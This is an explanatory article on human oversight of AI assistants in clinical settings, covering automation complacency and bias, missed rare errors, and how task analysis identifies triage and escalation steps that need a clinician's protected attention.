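# Human oversight of AI assistants in clinical work: which tasks need protected human attention

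## AI assistants in clinical work and what it means to protect a clinician's attention

Human oversight of AI assistants in clinical work means that a nurse, doctor or other clinician still makes the decisions that software helps to prepare. In emergency triage, for example, a nurse sorts patients by urgency as they arrive. Suppose a man in his seventies comes in with stomach pain. The nurse enters his pulse, blood pressure and temperature, all close to normal, and the software suggests level 3, the middle of a five-level scale. But the man is grey and sweating and answers her questions one word at a time, which her measurements don't show. She can accept the suggestion in a second, while examining him again would take several minutes that other people in the waiting room also need on a crowded evening.

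Hospitals usually adopt such software on condition that there is a *clinician in the loop*, who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that human oversight is also a legal duty for high-risk systems in the European Union. Whether that oversight protects the man with stomach pain depends on what the nurse does during her review and whether her shift leaves her enough time to do it.

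### What the assistants do and who uses them

An *AI assistant* is software that prepares, suggests or flags something in clinical work while a clinician still makes the decision. Some assistants are risk models, which use the medical record to calculate a patient's chance of an event. Others are language models, which write and summarise text.

Triage software proposes an urgency level from the patient's complaint and vital signs. Deterioration alerts run in the background on hospital wards and notify staff when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. Many screen for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Diagnostic tools mark a suspicious area on a scan or list conditions that might explain the symptoms. Ambient scribes draft the note from the audio of a consultation, and similar tools draft replies to patients' messages.

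Agents carry out a series of actions themselves. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Sofiya, an agent at Mount Sinai in New York that phones patients before a stenting procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The unit's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse with 37 years at the hospital told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. Other agents can reorder an emergency department's triage queue with little human input, so the clinician may no longer be in the loop. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for software that acts first, after which staff review some of its actions.

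The American Medical Association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81 percent of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38 percent in 2023. According to The ASCO Post, the survey included 1,692 physicians, and participation was voluntary. The most common tasks were summarising research and documenting care, and most of the use was fairly far removed from direct patient care.

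In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, 41 percent of nurses used AI regularly, against 57 percent of physicians (*Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out*, 2026). But while a doctor chooses to use a search tool, a sepsis alert appears in a nurse's record system because the hospital switched it on. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71 percent of hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, and about nine in ten of those used it to predict how inpatients would fare. When Black Book Research, a market-research firm, asked 202 nurses about particular tools in August 2026, 66 percent reported using predictive risk alerts and 59 percent staffing and acuity algorithms, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The sample is small, but these higher figures are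 what one would expect if nurses mostly encounter AI through tools their hospitals have switched on.

### Acuity, escalation and the attention they need

*Acuity* is how urgently a patient needs care. Emergency departments often record it as a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Patients are queued by level, so *undertriage*, giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition requires, makes someone already in danger wait longer. *Escalation* is calling in more senior or specialised help because a patient is, or may be, getting worse. A ward nurse escalates by telephoning the doctor on call or summoning a rapid-response team, and she often has to do this on suspicion, before any measurement has changed much.

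Both decisions depend partly on information that never enters the record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley who studies medical algorithms, told Scientific American that the models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, for example, patients in the bone marrow transplant unit wore a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses heard that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit, objected that those three signs change late in such a stroke. Slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient may come sooner, and the sensor measured none of them. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

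*Active attention* means forming one's own judgement from the patient and the source data, rather than approving an output. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, gave the same magazine an example. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might end up in her lungs. He refused, and the charge nurse insisted. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, so this account relies on Hart alone.

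Nothing in that workflow secured his attention or provided a way for his finding to influence a decision. The patient depended on a nurse willing to refuse an instruction and a doctor who happened to be within earshot. *Protected attention* is active attention that the workflow secures by allowing time, ordering steps, providing staff or preventing interruptions. For instance, a triage desk could require the nurse to enter her own triage level before the software displays one. That would be a *cognitive forcing function*, a design feature that requires the user to think before accepting advice.

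### Complacency and bias, omission and commission

Clinicians who use automation can make mistakes in how they check its output or in how much weight they give it. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency is worse when other tasks compete for attention. A doctor who has signed four hundred AI-drafted notes without finding a serious mistake, and who now skims the next one, is complacent if the drafts still contain errors often enough to matter. Errors may well be that common. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cites an evaluation in which ambient scribes introduced errors into 70 percent of notes, though that figure comes from earlier tools and gives little indication of how serious the errors were.

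*Automation bias* is giving automated advice more weight than it deserves when making a decision. It can affect even someone who has checked the information properly. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an example that involved no AI in the current sense. A patient had an order for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The handwritten entry on the medication record was correct, but the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed the mismatch, assumed the screen was right and gave the patient 300 mg of diltiazem. By the next morning, the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped markedly.

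Not all researchers separate complacency from bias in the same way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* counts it as bias when a clinician accepts a system's guidance and stops looking for further evidence, which overlaps considerably with poor checking. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A complacent reviewer needs time and a reason to look, while a biased reviewer has already looked and needs some support for acting on what she saw.

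The resulting errors also come in two forms. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the cases led to needless rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. In *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) describes a typical scene, as an illustration rather than data, in which a novice on a ward notices that a patient is slightly worse but puts off reporting it because the system has flagged nothing.

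Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each list of medicines contained one unsafe prescription. The software warned of it in some scenarios, and in others missed it and warned against a safe prescription instead. The remaining scenarios had no software support.

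| Software support | Students missed the unsafe prescription | Students left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% of scenarios | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Missed the unsafe item, false alert on a safe one | 78% | 64% |

The students could open a drug reference with one click and were told to double-check every time. They were beginners and had no real patients, so the percentages will not carry over to experienced staff, but the pattern is still instructive. Good alerts prevented most of the misses, which is a strong reason to have them, but students did worse with faulty alerts than with none.

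### Why a signature does not show judgement

AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer, the "final filter" for the software's output, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. A sign-off hides this inconsistency because it records only that someone with authority let the output through, not whether she examined the patient and came to the same view, found the output plausible, or clicked to clear the screen.

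Besides signatures, hospitals can log edits, overrides, acceptances and rejections, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists among the traces of human review. An edit or override is at least some evidence that a person compared the output with something else. Acceptance is much harder to interpret, because when an assistant is usually right, accepting its output is usually correct. If it is right in 95 of 100 cases, a doctor who judges every case and catches every mistake will accept 95 outputs, while one who approves everything without reading it will accept 100. Their acceptance rates would look similar in an audit, even though the second doctor approved mistakes for five patients.

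Logging whether the doctor opened the chart would not show whether they paid attention to it, either. Lyell and colleagues cite human factors research in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

Accepting an AI's advice can also be easier than rejecting it. In the prescribing experiment, students who agreed with an alert removed the medicine, while those who disagreed had to enter a reason. Limongi argues that when systems demand a justification for every disagreement, staff learn that it is easier to agree. In the Black Book poll, only 38 percent of nurses felt safe overriding AI. On wards where staff feel unsafe doing so, a run of acceptances may reflect caution about managers more than judgments about patients.

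### Why attention has to be rationed

Requiring clinicians to exercise real judgement on every output would take time from their other work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a rapid-response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. He told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which draws nurses away from patients staff already know are at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests the systems rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams.

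In a modest hypothetical case, a nurse receives twelve alerts in a twelve-hour shift and spends ten minutes checking each, for a total of two hours. At Mitchell's rate, one of those hours goes to patients who were not getting worse. In the Black Book poll, 55 percent of nurses said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output, and 63 percent said that AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones. These are self-reports from a small group, so they cannot show how many minutes anyone lost, but they are some evidence against assuming that review adds no work.

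Hospitals often buy AI assistants to save time, and AHRQ notes that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that saving. If staff check every draft as thoroughly as they would have written it, much of the saving disappears, but if they check nothing, errors reach patients. Hospitals therefore have to accept a lighter check on some outputs than on others. A wrong triage level needs a closer check than a clumsy sentence in a visit note, because it may leave a patient untreated for the next two hours, while the sentence can usually be corrected later.

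### Which steps, how to find them, and what protects them

A hospital therefore needs to work out which clinical steps require a clinician's active judgement and which require only a sign-off. It also needs to know how staff can identify the steps that require judgement before a patient is harmed, and how to keep attention on those steps once the assistant is in use, including on short-staffed nights.

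No single kind of evidence answers all three. Attention theory explains why people stop checking, but most of the research behind it comes from aviation and process control, so whether it applies to a hospital ward needs separate testing. *Task analysis*, which breaks work into goals, steps, decisions, cues and possible errors, can identify a decision that depends on something outside the record, such as a patient's colour. It doesn't measure how often clinicians get that decision wrong. Experimenters can come closer to measuring this with a *planted error*, a mistake they deliberately put into AI output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because they know the right answer, they can count the misses and compare them with unaided work, as Lyell and colleagues did. However, the setting is artificial, and the output often contains far more errors than a working system would make.

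Studies of systems in use include real patients and real interruptions. Their weakness is that hospitals often change protocols or staffing when they switch on an alert, and nobody knows what the nurse would have decided without it. Trials of protective designs can show whether a workflow change affects what clinicians do, at least for the task in the trial. Laws, guidance and ethical arguments can establish who ought to check an output and who is accountable for a missed error, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether that person had a fair chance of catching it.

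## Why people check reliable automation less

When engineers automated chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, they gave routine control to computers and kept a person on hand for the rest. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this arrangement tends to go wrong. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the computer in case it fails.

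People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that plants need automatic alarms to catch rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. A ward with deterioration alerts has the same problem. The hospital installs the alerts because nurses can't watch every patient's numbers all night, but those nurses are the only backup when an alert misses someone.

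A common remedy in the plants was to make operators log the readings. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Clicking "reviewed" under an AI-drafted note takes even less thought than copying a number.

Bainbridge's more serious objection was that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of those decisions are wrong. The argument is strongest when the computer has all the information the operator has, and in triage it often doesn't. A nurse who sees that a man is grey and sweating has grounds for overruling a suggested triage level of 3, even if the software is better than she is at calculating risk from his pulse and blood pressure. If she has only those two numbers, Bainbridge's objection fully applies.

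### How reliability draws attention elsewhere

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains both problems largely through attention. Suppose a nurse starts using a triage assistant. For the first few weeks she compares its triage levels with her own and finds that they nearly always match. She comes to expect this, and soon she assumes a suggestion is probably right before looking at the details. This is sensible up to a point, because the suggestion probably is right.

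Meanwhile, an ambulance arrives and a relative wants to know why his mother is still waiting. The nurse will hear about it quickly if she neglects either of them, but usually nothing happens if she doesn't check the software. So her attention moves to the other tasks, and every uneventful approval strengthens the habit. When the assistant eventually gets a patient's level wrong, she may not look at the vital signs at all, or she may look and notice only that nothing obviously contradicts level 3.

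Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, produced this effect in a laboratory. Volunteers spent four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They had to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability caught about a third of the faults the system missed, compared with about four-fifths in the alternating groups. When volunteers had only the engine gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were also flying the aircraft.

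Ordinary learning may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduced the basic effect, the difference between constant and varying reliability, and the improvement that follows when operators get control back from time to time. This suggests that complacency need not come from laziness, although fitting known results doesn't prove that people work the same way as the simulation.

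That would help explain why urging people to be careful works poorly. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either, and the bias affects teams as well as individuals. If a hospital responds to a missed error by reminding staff to check carefully or by adding a second signature, neither measure is likely to help much.

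A missed error doesn't prove that someone was complacent. A nurse with eight patients could check each monitor as often as the risk warrants and still be looking elsewhere when a reading changes. To judge whether she was complacent, we need to know how often she should have looked. Some researchers think errors like these are blamed on complacency too readily, and that many come from reasoning under uncertainty. If software usually marks tumours on scans, an unmarked scan is some evidence that there is no tumour. A radiologist who gives that evidence too much weight may miss a tumour without having been careless.

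The first failure after a long run of correct output is an especially useful test of how closely people check automation. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examined responses to that first failure and compared wrong advice, which can trigger automation bias, with missing advice, which can expose complacency. A clinician who has just seen a hundred good suggestions is likely to be less watchful than a volunteer who has already seen several bad ones, so experiments with frequent errors may overestimate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

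### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

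Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this rare-target effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent. The test setting may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that even specialist training doesn't remove the effect.

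A clinician who reviews AI output is also searching for a rare target, the assistant's mistakes. Her search may be harder than the radiologist's, because the radiologist knows what tumours look like. An error in a drafted note could be a wrong dose or a symptom the patient never mentioned, and either can appear in well-written prose.

Fewer errors can reach patients even when reviewers check less carefully. Suppose an assistant makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the reviewer catches 8, so 2 reach patients. The vendor then improves the assistant until it makes only 2 errors in 100 cases. The reviewer, now less watchful, catches 1 and misses the other. Patients are better off, even though her catch rate has dropped from 80 to 50 percent. But her review now stops only one error per hundred cases, down from eight. The hospital can reasonably keep the better software, but it should not count on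 her review to make up for the software's remaining failures, particularly if those are the dangerous ones.

### Staying busy without evaluating the content

Operators in the older experiments mostly watched gauges, whereas people who use AI agents type, approve and ask for changes, which can make them look and feel more attentive than they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had kept prompting and approving while paying attention only to whether the end result worked. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly replied with "yes", "no" and requests to fix something.

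Some users chose to skip checks on work that didn't matter much, which may be a reasonable use of their time. Others realised only afterwards that they had failed to check, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts.

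Lack of effort explains only a small part of this. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond what the task required. In 23 attempts they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk relevant to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In 5 of those 35, participants failed to recognise what the evidence meant, and in another 4 they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

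Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained. A hospital may therefore learn very little from asking a clinician how sure she is about an approval. Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair code.

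The participants were programmers with little at stake, and their success varied from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate doesn't carry over to clinical work. The breakdown of their checking is more useful. A doctor who tidies the wording of an AI-drafted discharge summary leaves an edit in the log, but she may never have compared the medicines with the patient's chart, so the edit is weaker evidence of judgement than it first appears.

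People seemed more alert for a short time after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had plainly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, a hospital can't expect one widely discussed AI error to keep its staff alert for long.

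### Displaying information and recommending an action

The effect on attention also depends on which part of the work the software takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides automation into four stages, which the table applies to the two main decisions here.

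| Stage | At the triage desk | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects vital signs and past visits on one screen | Records heart rate and breathing from a sensor |
| Analysing it | Estimates the chance that the patient will need intensive care | Calculates a deterioration score |
| Choosing an action | Suggests level 3 | Advises the nurse to call the rapid-response team |
| Acting | Puts the patient in the queue | Pages the team itself |

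Each stage can be automated to a higher or lower *level*. When choosing an action, for instance, software at a low level might give the nurse several options. At a higher level it picks one and goes ahead unless she vetoes it, and at the highest level it acts without her. A product can also use different levels at different stages. For example, it might calculate a risk score fully automatically, then leave the decision entirely to the doctor.

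Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, counting a later stage or a higher level as more automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It also correlated with poorer *situation awareness*, meaning people knew less about what was happening in the system they were supervising (−0.29). Human factors researchers sometimes call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

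The losses were most likely when automation selected an action rather than only analysing information. A triage tool selects an action when it suggests level 3, but not when it highlights an abnormal pulse. This is a reason to prefer highlighting when the nurse may need to reach a different conclusion from the software, although she then loses a recommendation that would usually have been right. A hospital shouldn't give up good recommendations lightly, because correct alerts prevented most of the misses in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

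The pooled results are only indirect evidence about clinical advice, because they concern complete breakdowns, after which people had to take over, whereas a wrong triage level looks exactly like a right one. Results also differed between experiments. Some showed no trade-off, and others showed that a medium level of automation worked best. Some human factors researchers doubt that stages and levels of automation describe how people behave in complex workplaces, and they want more research on the problems that designers of real systems face.

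A hospital's own rules can also turn a tool's analysis into a recommendation. In Adam Hart's emergency department, the sepsis flag was only an analysis, but the protocol attached to it made it a recommendation to give fluids.

### The clinical steps most at risk

The University of York's healthcare guide *Considering human-machine interaction* notes that clinical systems are not necessarily comparable to commercial aircraft. The differences could make the problem better or worse. An engine gauge in an experiment has a correct reading, while two experienced nurses can disagree about a triage level without either being careless. Meeting the patient may hold a nurse's attention better than a gauge would, but a crowded department may interrupt her more often than she would be interrupted in an experiment. Hospitals therefore can't use the laboratory work to predict how many errors their staff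 will miss, but it can help them identify which steps to worry about most.

Steps where the assistant is usually right need protected human attention. The University of York guide gives the hypothetical example of an automatic insulin pump in intensive care. The pump has managed patients with sepsis successfully before, but it fails to recognise that its current patient needs tighter blood sugar control. In the example, the pump explains its decisions, and a clinician trained in its possible faults spots the problem. This could happen, but relying on it during a busy night seems optimistic, given the evidence that training does not prevent automation bias.

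Heavy workload adds to the risk. At triage, the nurse has the least attention to spare for each suggestion when the waiting room is full, which is also when an undertriaged patient waits longest for treatment.

A step is also more exposed to missed errors when the reviewer has no independent cue, meaning information that came from neither the assistant nor the data it used. Bainbridge observed that people who control a process by hand notice abnormal changes in the variables they use for the task, but may miss changes in others. By analogy, a nurse who helps a patient out of bed may notice that he has become unsteady, which someone reading his vital signs in a central monitoring room cannot see. Cues also take time to gather. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A rapid-response nurse who reaches an unfamiliar patient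 doesn't have that time, so she depends heavily on what the software shows her and what the ward nurse has noticed.

Late feedback makes the habit hard to correct. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may account for some of that. Clinicians often get no such feedback. If a nurse accepts a suggestion that undertriages a patient, the patient may collapse on another ward the next day. Unless someone tells the nurse, she will remember it as another good suggestion.

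Escalation at night can combine all of these conditions. For example, an alert has not gone off for a patient who is slowly getting worse, and on most nights that would be correct. One nurse is covering many beds and last spoke to him four hours ago. If he survives until the day team moves him to intensive care, she may never find out that there was a reason to call at 3 a.m.

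## How task analysis identifies the steps that need a clinician

A hospital's triage procedure may describe the nurse's review in one line, such as "check the suggested level and confirm". In practice, the nurse looks at the patient, asks questions, takes measurements and decides how worried to be. Software can help with some of these steps far better than with others. Task analysis breaks the review into steps small enough for the hospital to decide separately whether each one needs a clinician.

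### Goals and steps

*Hierarchical task analysis* starts with a goal, divides it into steps, and divides those again where more detail would help. A plan sets the order of the steps and the conditions for skipping any. A short version for the triage desk might look like this:

Goal: decide how soon the patient needs a doctor.

1. Look at the patient as he comes in.
2. Ask what is wrong and how it started.
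3. Measure pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level.
4. Choose a triage level.
   - 4.1 Form an impression of how ill he is.
   - 4.2 Read the software's suggestion.
   - 4.3 Compare the two and settle any difference.
   - 4.4 Enter the level.
5. Tell him where to wait and when to come back to the desk.

The plan starts with step 1. If the patient looks close to collapse, he goes straight to the resuscitation room. Otherwise, steps 2 and 3 follow in either order, then steps 4 and 5.

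Even this small breakdown reveals a problem that nobody would notice from "check and confirm". If the suggestion appears as soon as the nurse saves the vital signs, she will read it before she has formed her own impression, and she may not form one at all.

A common rule is to stop breaking a task into smaller steps when the chance of getting a step wrong, multiplied by the severity of the consequences, is too small to matter.

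The method works best on actions that an observer can see. *A comprehensive method for the quantification of medication error probability* includes an analysis of an emergency department in Hamadan, Iran, that lists 5 tasks and 31 subtasks. The researchers built it by interviewing one experienced nurse. The first task, admitting the patient, consists of recording personal details, noting the bed number, writing down the medical history and putting on a wristband. That may be enough for a study of medication errors, but a hospital using it to decide where to use an AI triage assistant would find no step in which anyone judges how ill the patient looks.

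### Cues and judgements

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of methods for finding out how experts make decisions, including the parts they don't normally put into words. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) found 81 articles from 13 countries that used it to study clinicians' decisions in real settings.

One of these methods, the *critical decision method*, is an interview about a single difficult case that the expert handled. She first tells the whole story. The interviewer then builds a timeline with her and returns to each point where she could have acted differently, asking what she noticed, what she expected to happen next, and what a newer nurse would have missed. A triage nurse might begin by saying that a man "just looked wrong" and remember only on the third pass that his wife was answering the questions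 for him. The analyst then has a cue and knows that it was never recorded.

Asking about a real case matters because people who describe their work in general terms tend to recite the procedure. But the nurse knows how the case ended, so she may remember being more certain than she was.

In *Critical care physician cognitive task analysis*, Fackler, Watts and colleagues (2009) tried these methods in two intensive care units to see whether hospitals could understand doctors' mental work well enough to share it out after working hours were limited. A hospital that uses an AI assistant faces a similar problem, because it is sharing some of that work with software.

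### What these analyses found about escalation

For *Improving escalation of deteriorating patients through cognitive task analysis*, Ede, Hutton and colleagues interviewed 30 experienced staff from two British hospitals, including ward nurses, outreach and sepsis nurses, physiotherapists and one doctor. They compared what the staff did with the official response to NEWS2, a warning score that British hospitals calculate from vital signs. The official response had 8 tasks, and the interviews added 24 more, mostly judgements and decisions.

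The experts considered 9 of the 32 tasks mentally demanding and likely to vary from person to person. The researchers mapped how the tasks depend on one another and found that three of the nine were closely linked: pulling the data together, deciding whether to escalate, and deciding what to do in the meantime. An assistant that summarises the chart takes over part of the data work. If its summary leaves out that a patient has hardly passed urine since midnight, the nurse may decide not to escalate and may leave the patient's fluids unchanged.

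In the same interviews, staff found it hard to assemble data from several badly designed record systems, which is a good reason to use an assistant. The researchers called for better systems to relieve staff of that work. Looking up the last six blood pressures takes effort but very little judgement, so a hospital can protect the decision to escalate without making nurses look up the readings by hand.

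Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention, so observation is a useful check. For *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* (Ede, Kent and colleagues, 2024), a researcher followed clinical staff in two NHS trusts for 105 hours and recorded 151 escalations. The hierarchical task analysis had three main parts and 27 smaller tasks: 15 for detecting deterioration, 8 for communicating it and 4 for acting on it.

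Concern about the warning score prompted 49 percent of the escalations. The other 51 percent began with something else, most often bleeding, infection, chest pain or a drop in oxygen that had already resolved. The researchers counted any communication about a clinical change as an escalation, so these figures don't show that the score missed half of all deteriorating patients. But software built around the score would not be triggered in many of the situations where staff decide to speak up.

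Staff other than nurses and doctors also noticed problems. One healthcare assistant, who had just helped a patient to walk, saw that the patient was more breathless than in earlier sessions. She told the nurse in charge, who sent the ward round to that patient next, and the doctors ordered a chest X-ray and a full review. A housekeeper passed on another patient's complaint of pain. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care*, which pools 24 interview and observation studies, lists similar signs that warning scores don't capture well, including tiredness, skin colour and a change in personality.

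"Calling for help" also turned out to cover several different jobs. Ede and colleagues could classify 137 of the observed escalations:

| Type of call | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-focused | 42% | The caller knows what she wants, such as antibiotics or a review |
| Informative | 36% | The caller reports a score because policy requires it, usually with little concern |
| General concern | 19% | The caller is worried but can't say what is wrong or what should happen |
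| Spontaneous | 4% | Staff discuss a patient because they happen to be in the same place |

An assistant could probably send many of the informative messages itself, which would free staff to attend to the patients they are worried about. Calls about a general concern need a clinician. They are based on the least data, so an assistant drafting them from the record would have little to include.

### What nurses look for at triage

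Researchers have studied triage judgement more through interviews than through formal task analysis. Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025), in *Assessments Under Pressure*, interviewed 11 British triage nurses and worked through written cases with them. As the nurses gained experience, their assessments became less structured and more intuitive. A step-by-step analysis based on the triage protocol may therefore describe a beginner's assessments better than an experienced nurse's.

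Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* that written cases give nurses the relevant information already selected, whereas nurses at the triage desk have to find it themselves. An analyst who relies on written cases will learn how nurses weigh cues but may miss how they get them. The cues can be very simple. An emergency nurse interviewed for *Exploring Clinical Decision-Making Competencies of Emergency Nurses in Trauma Care in Indonesia* usually began by looking at the patient's breathing and reacted at once to any added breath sounds.

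The doctors and nurses in *inproTeamED*, a 2026 study of reasoning in emergency departments, thought it very important to make their own unbiased assessment of each patient. They warned against simply accepting an interpretation from someone earlier in the chain, such as a family doctor who had barely seen the patient. An assistant's suggested level also comes from earlier in the chain, from software that has not seen the patient.

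### Predicting the errors

Once analysts have the steps and cues, they can predict where mistakes are likely. One method is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven participants applied it over three focus groups. They classified each step by type, such as action, check or selection, then chose the plausible errors from a standard list. For each error, they described the consequences, looked for a later step that could correct it, rated its likelihood and seriousness, and proposed a remedy.

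Step 4.3 in the triage example, where the nurse compares her impression with the software's suggestion, is a check. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* gives the standard list of errors, which includes checks that are omitted, incomplete or done at the wrong time. If the nurse compared the suggestion only with the vital signs, which the software has already used, the check would be incomplete and the man with stomach pain would wait at level 3. The error could then be caught only if somebody looked at him again in the waiting room.

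*Failure mode and effect analysis* scores each possible failure. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), staff on a hospital's children's wards multiplied ratings for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The product, called the *risk priority number*, is easy to produce in a meeting but can mislead, because the ratings are ranks rather than quantities. On scales from 1 to 10, a rare fatal error rated 2 for frequency, 10 for severity and 3 for difficulty of detection scores 60. A frequent nuisance rated 8, 2 and 4 scores 64, so it ranks higher than the fatal error.

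Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when nothing breaks. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work. For each instruction, they consider what would happen if it never came, came when it was unsafe, came too early or late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. Suppose triage software correctly ranks waiting patients using vital signs from 90 minutes ago, and the nurse follows the queue as the policy requires. Neither has made a mistake, but a man with stomach pain has been getting worse for an hour and nobody has entered new vital signs.

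### When a step needs protection

These methods can identify dozens of steps where errors could occur, far more than staff have time to protect. The first steps to consider for protection are those where an error could kill a patient or cause irreversible harm.

The possibility of severe harm shouldn't be enough by itself to show that a step needs a clinician, since almost any clinical step could hurt somebody badly in unlucky circumstances. The analysis should also consider whether the decisive cue is in the record. The man's grey skin is not in the record, so the nurse's judgement adds information that the software cannot have.

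Protecting a step is less urgent when a later check comes in time and the person doing it has something to check against. A pharmacist who compares a drug list with the original prescription provides a stronger check than a doctor who first sees the man three hours later, after reading "level 3" on the screen.

The argument for protecting clinicians' attention is stronger in ambiguous cases, because a reviewer with no clear reason to disagree is likely to accept the AI's suggestion.

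The clinician may also need to have assessed the patient herself so that she can recognise later changes. *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* defines situation awareness as including the ability to anticipate what will happen next. A nurse who has only approved a triage level can't tell two hours later whether the man looks greyer than he did before. Because she had helped with the earlier walks, the healthcare assistant on the ward recognised that her patient was more breathless. This can justify protecting a step even where the software is more accurate than the nurse, because she will have to look after the patient when the software has no information to use.

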